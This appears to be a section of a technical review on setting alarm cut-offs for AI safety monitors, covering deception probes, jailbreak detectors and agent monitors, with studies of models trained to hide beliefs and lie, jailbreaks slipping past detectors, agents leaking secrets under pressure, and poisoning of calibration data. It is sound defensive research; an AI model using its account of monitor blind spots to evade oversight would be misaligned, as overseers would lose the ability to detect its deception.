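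The procedure uses no attacks, so the TPR remains unknown until someone tests it. The false-alarm rate may also differ on the text that the monitor is later used on. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and a new kind of harmless text scores half a standard deviation higher, a 5% cut-off will flag 12.6% of it (2.5 times as much) and a 1% cut-off will flag 3.4% (3.4 times as much). The same shift therefore causes a proportionally larger increase in false alarms when the cut-off is stricter.

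### A deception probe calibrated on ordinary chat

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, whose role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging data appeared in earlier sections, report the best-known result of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They set the cut-off so that their probe would flag 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception. At this cut-off, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their evaluation datasets. Its AUROC for separating deceptive from honest responses in those datasets was between 0.96 and 0.999.

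The chat responses are a useful control because they show that the probe rarely fires on ordinary text, which makes up most of what a chatbot writes. But the 1% false-positive rate doesn't apply to honest responses in the evaluation settings, such as an honest report by a model acting as a trader. A probe that fired on any mention of insider trading would also rarely fire on ordinary chat and would catch nearly every deceptive report. The high AUROCs rule out such a crude probe, because it would rank honest and deceptive reports about equally.

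A probe with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. Suppose its AUROC on a dataset is 0.96, the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off catches 95% of the deceptive responses. The probe would then also flag 20% of the honest ones. With an AUROC of 0.999, it would flag only 0.3%. These rates are calculated from assumed score distributions, but they show why a study should report the FPR on honest responses from the same setting as well as the FPR on unrelated chat.

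The 1% figure now looks doubtful. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the published performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the original paper. The original paper describes averaging the token scores within each response and setting the cut-off so that 1% of the chat responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of their scores. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive role-play responses that the probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

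The corrected cut-off catches less, so it must be higher, and the original presumably flagged more than 1% of the chat responses. A few short answers with high scores could have this effect. If three one-word answers score 2 and 97 hundred-word answers score about 0, then 3% of the answers score 2 but only 0.03% of the words do. The 99th percentile is therefore 2 for answers and about 0 for words.

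Cooney and colleagues also tested cut-offs from ordinary chat on a harder target. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They set each probe's cut-off to flag 1% of the responses in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. A probe built like Apollo's had a typical AUROC of 0.75 on these models, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers left unflagged) was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Another probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", had the same AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. By the bell-curve formula, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so the badly placed cut-off removed nearly all of the first probe's advantage over guessing.

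### From curated prompts to real users

Alpaca and similar collections are tidier than what people actually type into a chatbot. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how much this matters for detecting jailbreaks. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters:

- a linear probe, trained by logistic regression on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts
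- MTK, which compares a prompt with known harmless and harmful prompts at each layer
- GradSafe, which compares the gradients that prompts produce
- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations

An added baseline used only perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. The attacks came from 12 published families, such as persuasive rewording and translation.

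Tehabsim and colleagues first took each cut-off from 200 prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, with a budget of 5%. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages, ToxicChat and WildChat. For comparison, they also took cut-offs from about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The linear probe's results were:

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly cut-off | FPR on WildChat, Dolly cut-off | Attacks caught, Dolly cut-off | Attacks caught, ToxicChat cut-off |
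|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The other methods had the same problem. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of method and model flagged more than 5% of the harmless prompts, although one flagged only 5.2%. The exception, HiddenDetect on Mistral, flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts but caught only 3.7% of the attacks.

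Chance explains little of this. A cut-off based on 200 prompts won't give a rate of exactly 5% even on more prompts from the same source. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that the measured rate would exceed about 9% only one time in 20 if the calibration and test prompts were interchangeable. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 rates were above that, including all four for the linear probe. Most cases remained above the bound after a correction for the number of comparisons.

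The small size of the Dolly calibration set doesn't explain the extra false alarms either, at least for MTK. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it still raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly cut-off. They ran this control only for MTK, but the number of calibration prompts should affect the probe in much the same way.

Some of the probe's excess may come from calibrating on text that resembles its training data. Dolly supplied 300 of the probe's 800 harmless training prompts. The calibration prompts were different Dolly prompts, but the probe had learned to give low scores to this kind of text, which lowers the cut-off. This can't be the only cause, because the perplexity baseline has no harmless training prompts and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat. Setting a probe's cut-off on held-out harmless training data risks the same error.

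### The price of a correct cut-off

Setting the cut-offs on ToxicChat prompts lowered the probe's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts to about 3% to 5%, but the probe then caught far fewer attacks. On Vicuna, the average share caught fell from 76.5% with the Dolly cut-off to 40.3%. The probe's scores and AUROC are the same with either cut-off. It caught more attacks with the Dolly cut-off because that cut-off allowed two and a half to four times the permitted false alarms. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, the Llama-2 probe with the Dolly cut-off would raise about 2,100 false alarms per attack caught on ToxicChat-like traffic, compared with the roughly 520 its designer had planned for.

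With a budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average:

| Model | Probe's mean AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% | Attacks caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

MTK on Llama-3 had the highest mean AUROC, 0.962, and caught 17.4% of attacks at this budget. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to catching 57%. The actual scores are distributed differently, with many attacks just below the cut-off, which AUROC alone can't show.

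Detection can also change abruptly with the cut-off. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK's TPR rose from 11% to 100% as its FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Reporting only one of these points would make the detector look either nearly useless or perfect on that family. Plotting TPR against FPR over the range of plausible budgets is more informative than reporting either point alone.

The averages weight every family equally, although some contain 500 prompts and one only 19, so a few prompts can noticeably change an average. They also hide families that a detector mostly misses. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. The attacks were all existing ones, not adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably evade them more often.

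### Too many alarms or too few

A transferred cut-off can also fire too rarely. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, used a probe to find places where a model may be reciting its training data, so that they could alter the activations only there. They set its cut-off so that the probe would fire at 10% of the token positions in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Without changing the cut-off, they then measured how often the probe fired on other text:

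| Text | Share of positions above the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Held-out text from the Pile | 10.1% |
| Instructions from UltraChat | 12.7% |
| Long passages | 11.3% |
| Text with many names | 10.7% |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 5.7% |
| Answers with many numbers | 3.8% |

The cut-off worked as intended on held-out text from the same source, but on number-heavy answers the probe fired less than half as often as planned. These figures are firing rates rather than false-positive rates, because no one had labelled the positions as recited or not. If the probe scores number-heavy text lower in general, it will also miss more recitation there. Similarly, in a safety monitor, a false-positive rate well below the budget could mean that the cut-off is too high for that kind of text and lets attacks through.

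Monitors for AI agents also have false-alarm rates that change with the data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a cut-off with a 10% false-alarm budget flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been about one in 570. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* set its cut-offs on harmless validation data, and its false-alarm rates differed between data sources. The overall rate can therefore meet the budget while one group of users gets many more false alarms than the rest.

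### When a new cut-off isn't enough

If the probe also separates the classes less well on the new data, recalibrating it can only trade false alarms for missed cases. FAR.AI had this problem with lie detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), which studied a method for training models to be honest when most of the people or models judging their answers are easy to fool. A linear probe on the model's middle layer checks each response. Responses it flags go to an expensive reviewer who can recognise lies, and the rest go to a cheap one. The method saves money only if the probe flags few honest responses.

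Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes trained on three datasets. DolusChat is the dataset they used to train the models, and it pairs truthful and deceptive answers to the same question. MASK contains questions with varying pressure to lie, and TrueFalseFacts contains simple factual statements. For each probe they set the cut-off to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat and measured the share of honest DolusChat responses that it flagged:

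| Probe trained on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

Each cut-off was already adjusted to the target data using labelled lies, so the differences reflect how much worse the transferred probes separate honest responses from lies, rather than the effect of an old cut-off. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a Qwen probe that flags 43% of honest responses while catching 90% of lies would catch only about 19% of lies at an FPR of 1%, and the Llama probe trained on TrueFalseFacts would catch 51%.

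The source of the responses mattered as well as the topic. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the model's own truthful responses at cut-offs that caught nearly all the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend matching the probe's training data to the data it will be used on, and consider this the most important choice in the method. That advice seems right, particularly for the Qwen probes, which no calibration set could fix.

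### Should the calibration data come from real traffic?

If a probe still ranks well, the obvious remedy is to set its cut-off on realistic text, and the evidence mostly supports this. Tehabsim and colleagues found that cut-offs carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set cut-offs to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The same cut-offs flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS, another collection of real conversations.

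Karne's result, two to nearly four times the budget, reflects a smaller shift in scores than the linear probe's move from Dolly to real users, because Karne's budget was stricter. On a bell curve, it corresponds to scores about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for the linear probe. The monitors were different, so the comparison is rough, but public chat logs seem to be a better starting point than curated instructions, and a company's own traffic should be better still.

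Real traffic contains some attacks, and nobody has labelled them. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), unlabelled bad cases usually have high scores and so push the cut-off up, which reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more bad cases.

How much this matters depends on the share of attacks among the calibration messages. With 10,000 messages and an FPR budget of 1%, 100 messages score above the cut-off. If one of those is an attack, the other 99 are harmless and the FPR is almost exactly as planned. But if 200 of the 10,000 messages are attacks and all of them score above every harmless message, the cut-off falls in the middle of the attacks. The monitor will then miss half of them, although a lower cut-off would have caught them all with no false alarms.

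Reviewers don't have to label all the calibration data to clean it, because only the highest scores determine the cut-off. They could read the 300 highest-scoring of the 10,000 messages, remove the attacks they find, and set the cut-off so that 1% of the remaining messages score above it. An attack further down the list would hardly change the cut-off. However, reviewers have to keep harmless messages that look suspicious. Removing those would make the cut-off too low, and the monitor would then flag similar messages from real users.

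WildChat's harmless labels come from an automatic process, which could easily make this mistake. It could also label some attacks as harmless, so that the test counts correct alarms as false ones. Tehabsim and colleagues checked for missed attacks by removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak, which made little difference.

Attackers might also put bad cases into the calibration data. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that even a few can sharply reduce detection. A calibration set therefore needs protection from tampering, which is harder when the data comes straight from live traffic than when people have checked and stored it.

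A cut-off can produce more false alarms than intended when traffic changes after calibration. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studied monitors that look for groups of accounts trying to copy a model through its answers. These monitors analyse traffic and don't use probes, but their cut-offs are set in a similar way. Cut-offs set on early weeks flagged 12% of later harmless weeks, when the intended rate was 1%. The later weeks included more extreme individual users than any calibration week, and the traffic as a whole had drifted. The paper recommends calibrating on whole past weeks, because mixing accounts from different weeks breaks up the clusters and trends that these monitors respond to. A cut-off set on such a mix looks fine in testing but then fires constantly.

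Updating the language model can also change a cut-off's FPR, even if the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim kept the probe, the cut-off and the test prompts fixed and replaced the language model with an updated version. In 18 comparisons with an intended FPR of 1%, the actual rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18, so anyone who checked only the AUROC after an update would have missed these changes.

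A simple check can detect when a model update has changed the false positive rate (FPR), without new labels. It runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and estimates the new FPR from the average and spread of their scores. In a larger set of comparisons covering many layers, it detected 92% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, and it correctly passed 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected only 2% of these changes.

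Taking a new cut-off from the stored prompts brought the FPR back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first part of the study. The new cut-off doesn't necessarily restore the earlier TPR, which the operator can measure only with labelled attacks. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic, or the new cut-off will have the same fault as one taken from Dolly.

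## How much data does a cut-off need, and what counts as one case?

A cut-off can miss its false-alarm budget even when the new harmless text comes from the same source as the calibration set. The cut-off depends on only the few highest scores in that set, which vary from sample to sample.

Statistical theory gives the size of this effect. If the cut-off is the r-th largest of m independent harmless scores, and ties are rare, the FPR on further text from the same source follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1. Its average is r/(m + 1). This is true whatever the distribution of the scores themselves. Some examples:

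| Harmless cases | Budget | Cases above the cut-off | Middle 90% of actual FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 3.1% to 8.3% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.4% to 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.85% to 1.18% |

With 200 prompts, a cut-off meant for 1% could easily produce three times as many false alarms as planned, or fewer than half.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show the problem in a simulation. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 negatives, and for each took the lowest cut-off that at most 5% of the negatives exceeded. Only about half of these cut-offs had a true FPR below 5%. Estimating the FPR by five-fold cross-validation didn't help.

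### The minimum number of harmless cases

To be confident that a particular cut-off stays within its budget, a user has to set it more strictly. The strictest cut-off available from the data is the highest score among the harmless cases, so the minimum sample size is the smallest number of cases at which that cut-off gives the required confidence.

Let α be the budget, and let x be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless text exceeds. The highest calibration score breaks the budget only if it is below x, which means that all m calibration scores are below x. Each has a probability of 1 − α of being below x, so the probability that all of them are is (1 − α)^m. For this to be at most δ, the number of cases must satisfy

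m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Budget | Minimum harmless cases | Average FPR with that many cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.033% |

(Tong and colleagues give the same formula, but their text swaps two of the examples. A budget of 10% with 95% confidence needs 29 cases, and a budget of 5% with 90% confidence needs 45.)

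As the last column shows, with so little data the cut-off's FPR is on average only about a third of the 5% allowed, so it misses positives that a better-placed cut-off would catch. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, a cut-off with an FPR of exactly 5% would catch 64% of the positives, while one with an FPR of 1.7% would catch 45%.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, from 2026, applies a milder rule to test data and leaves the TPR at 1% FPR blank when a test set has under 100 negatives. One of the blanks is for a dataset with 27 honest answers, which are the negatives here, although the best probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on it. The rule removes figures that nobody could measure, but 100 negatives are still too few to measure the TPR at 1% FPR reliably. Even on the paper's role-play data, with 371 honest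 answers, a 1% cut-off allows only three false positives. The true FPR of such a cut-off would be between about 0.4% and 2.1% in 90% of cases.

### Taking the r-th largest score

With more than the minimum number of cases, the user can move the cut-off down from the highest score to the second highest, the third highest and so on. The r-th largest score breaks the budget if fewer than r of the calibration scores are above x. The number above x follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of this is

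P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1)

The rule is to take the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. An equivalent method is to find the 95% upper bound of the Beta distribution for each r and take the largest r whose bound is within the budget.

Here is the calculation for 100 harmless cases and a budget of 5%:

| Cut-off | Probability that the FPR is above 5% |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.6% |
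| Second highest | 3.7% |
| Third highest | 11.8% |
| Sixth highest | 61.6% |

With 100 calibration cases, the second-highest score is the lowest cut-off that gives 95% confidence of keeping the FPR within the 5% budget. Its FPR is 2.0% on average, with an upper bound of 4.7%. The ordinary 5% cut-off is the sixth-highest score, which five of the cases exceed, and its FPR exceeds the budget more often than not. With a 10% budget, the lowest cut-off that gives 95% confidence is the fifth-highest score, with an upper bound of 8.9%.

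A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. It requires the FPR to be within the budget only on average, over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. Setting the cut-off at the highest of 19 scores meets a 5% budget on average, since 1/(19 + 1) is 5%, but any particular cut-off set this way has a 38% chance of giving an FPR above 5%.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the two guarantees on a monitor that checks a model's output as the model writes it. In their tests on mathematics problems, both versions kept false alarms within their guaranteed limits. The version with the weaker guarantee caught more wrong solutions because its cut-off was less strict. They suggest the stronger guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there is enough calibration data. That seems right for most monitors, since an operator usually sets one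 cut-off and has to keep using it.

Neither guarantee holds if the calibration cases were also training cases, for the reason given in the previous section.

### One check or one task?

The formulas count independent cases, but a monitor often checks the same task many times. An AI agent may call its language model dozens of times while doing one job, and the probe can raise an alarm at any call. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

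1 − (1 − p)^n

At a rate of 5% per check, this gives:

| Checks per task | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Real checks of the same task are rarely independent. If 5% of checks raise a false alarm and each task is checked ten times, the share of tasks with a false alarm can range from 5%, when every check of a task gets the same score, to 50%, when no task has more than one false alarm. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate per check how many tasks the monitor will interrupt.

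Raghav (2026) measured both rates in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. In this experiment, one AI agent presses another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token. A linear probe reads the second agent's activations before each call and predicts whether that call will leak the secret. With Qwen3-32B, a cut-off set to flag 5% of calls in harmless control runs caught 31 of 38 leaks in the test. It also flagged 5.5% of calls in runs where the agent was under pressure but never leaked.

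These runs had a median of 23 scored calls. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per call, about 69% of runs would contain at least one false alarm if the calls were independent. The actual figure was 59%, because alarms tended to cluster in the same runs. If each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, the relevant rate is the 5.5% per call. If an alarm shuts the agent down, the monitor would stop more than half of the runs in which the agent did nothing wrong.

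The usual solution is to give each task one score, the highest from any of its checks, and to set the cut-off using those scores. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the order-statistic rule to these highest scores, so the guarantee covers the whole run. Schirmer and colleagues also count at most one false alarm per output, however many steps the monitor checks.

This makes the cut-off much stricter. When Raghav chose one that stopped about 5% of the non-leaking runs, the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaks. Raghav set that cut-off using the test runs, to show the trade-off. An operator could have used a cut-off set from the training runs, but that one stopped 29% of the non-leaking runs.

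Another option is to divide the budget among the checks. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, compare the two approaches for detectors of AI-written text. In their example, three detectors each read a document at four lengths, which makes 12 checks. If the checks share a 1% budget equally, no alarm is possible with fewer than 1,199 human-written calibration documents. With one maximum per document, 99 are enough. (Both numbers are for the weaker guarantee, and neither ensures that the detectors catch much.)

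Using each document's highest score also lets a monitor stop at the first alarm. The highest score so far can't exceed the highest score over the whole document, so stopping early adds no false alarms. But the calibration documents need to go through every planned check. For an agent monitor, this means calibrating on complete tasks of the kind the agent will do, since longer tasks give the probe more chances to raise an alarm.

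Repeated checks don't add independent cases to the calibration set either. A hundred tasks with ten checks each produce 1,000 scores, but if the ten scores within each task are nearly identical, they contain little more information than 100 scores. That is too few for a 1% budget, which requires 299.

### What happened when cut-offs were fixed in advance

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, from October 2026, tests the whole procedure in four settings. The author, Gao, used the order-statistic rule at 95% confidence, with budgets of 5% and 10%, and fixed every cut-off before scoring the test data. The probes had different targets:

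- whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation
- whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request
- whether an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, will carry out an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's output
- whether a browser agent in ST-WebAgentBench will fail its task

For comparison, Gao built monitors that used only the visible text, and others that combined the text with activations. The TPRs at the fixed cut-offs were:

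| Setting | Negative calibration cases | Text only, 5% | Text and activations, 5% | Text only, 10% | Text and activations, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 38% | 64% | 67% | 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 61% | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 3% | 58% | 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no cut-off | no cut-off | no cut-off | no cut-off |

Activations improved detection in the first two settings. At the 5% cut-off, the gain was 26 percentage points for high-stakes messages (95% interval 15 to 43) and 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At the 10% cut-off, both gains were smaller, and the gain for high-stakes messages could be due to chance. About a fifth of the refusal requests in the test had also appeared in the training data, but without them the gain at 5% was still 8 points. Neither combined monitor reached 80% TPR, Gao's goal for both budgets, although their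 AUROCs were 0.957 and 0.935.

The rule's strictness causes part of the shortfall. With 69 negatives, the rule required the 5% cut-off to be the highest score, and the combined monitor flagged only 0.7% of the low-stakes test messages. For refusals, an ordinary 10% cut-off would have raised the activation probe's TPR from 78% to 81%, but the actual FPR at that cut-off was 11.4%.

For AgentDojo, a case is ten attempts by the agent at the same task. It counts as harmless if at least one attempt was safe and as unsafe if at least one was unsafe, so the same case can be both. A false alarm means the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt.

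One probe, which averaged the activations over the agent's whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for single runs. It caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% cut-off and four at the 10% cut-off. The 5% cut-off was the second-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases, each represented by its highest-scoring safe attempt. A few harmless cases with extreme scores hardly affect the AUROC, but they can push a cut-off set this way above the score of every unsafe case.

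With a 10% budget, the three main monitors had the opposite problem and flagged too many harmless test cases. One flagged 18.7%, which is too many to be due to chance, and the other two flagged 20%. The calibration set was large enough for that budget, so the harmless cases apparently differed even between two parts of the same benchmark, which used different user tasks.

The definition of a case also affects detection. In a later analysis with one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at a 5% cut-off, compared with 2 of 38 when each case had ten attempts. A developer whose agent never retries a task therefore can't use the ten-attempt results directly.

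On ST-WebAgentBench, the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget. The monitor therefore abstained, meaning it had no cut-off and never raised an alarm. This made its FPR zero, which Gao doesn't count as a success.

There were too few independent cases, even though the test set alone had 2,237 scored actions. The shortfall was small, since the highest of 23 scores meets a 10% budget with 91% confidence, or a 12.2% budget with 95% confidence. An operator who could accept either of those could have used the probe, provided they chose before seeing the test results.

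Gao also trained a monitor for refusals to separate the classes at FPRs of up to 10%, the only ones that matter for these budgets. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% cut-off its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing by AUROC would therefore have selected the worse monitor for that budget. This result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A version trained for the 5% budget had a TPR of only 57%, compared with 72% for the original.

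The samples are so small that, with none of 38 unsafe cases caught, the true TPR could still be as high as about 9%. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe test cases for AgentDojo and 29 harmless ones for ST-WebAgentBench, but each test fell one or two cases short. The analyses of high-stakes messages and refusals were retrospective. Both agent tests used one layer of one seven-billion-parameter model, and the AgentDojo test used only one type of attack. The settings also aren't a random sample of monitoring problems, so we can't use them to estimate how often activation monitors fail in general.

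### What the guarantee assumes

The order-statistic rule works for any distribution of scores, but it requires the calibration cases and the later harmless cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. Near-copies of one prompt are not independent, and new users, topics or tools can change the distribution. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture of cases as a whole, not to each type within it. In AgentDojo, the text monitor's 5% cut-off flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14% of those involving the messaging service Slack, although that 14% was only two cases.

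If the distribution changes, there is still a limit to how much the FPR can rise. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. "A harmless case scores above the cut-off" is one such event, so its probability can't change by more than that distance, d:

new FPR ≤ old FPR + d

A cut-off that meets its budget α on the old data therefore has an FPR of at most α + d on the new data. Mandap and colleagues prove this for document screening. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a more general version, in which older calibration cases can have less weight if they are likely to differ more from the new ones.

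For small budgets, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Suppose that harmless scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off has an FPR of 1%, and all harmless scores then rise by the same amount:

| Rise in scores | Total variation distance | Upper bound on the FPR | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 19.7% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
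| 1 standard deviation | 38.3% | 39.3% | 9.2% |

Guaranteeing an FPR of at most 2% would require a distance of at most 1%, which corresponds to a rise of only 0.025 standard deviations.

The distance is also seldom known, because it depends on every event that might distinguish the two distributions, including rare ones that a modest sample may not contain. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call the distance impractical to estimate without knowing the probability densities of both distributions. Mandap and colleagues write that a small sample from deployment can't establish a limit on it without further assumptions about the documents.

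Correia and Louizos instead bound the effect of a shift using a different distance between the old and new scores, one they can estimate from samples. One version needs no labels for the new data. But their main bounds concern the average effect over all error rates from 0 to 100%, and that average can be small even when there is a large relative increase in an error rate of 1%.

An operator who can collect cases known to be harmless from the new source can run the monitor on them at the old cut-off and count the alarms, without estimating any distance. The minimum sample sizes from earlier in this section apply here too. If none of 299 independent harmless cases sets off the monitor, its FPR on that source is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 such cases, again with no alarms.
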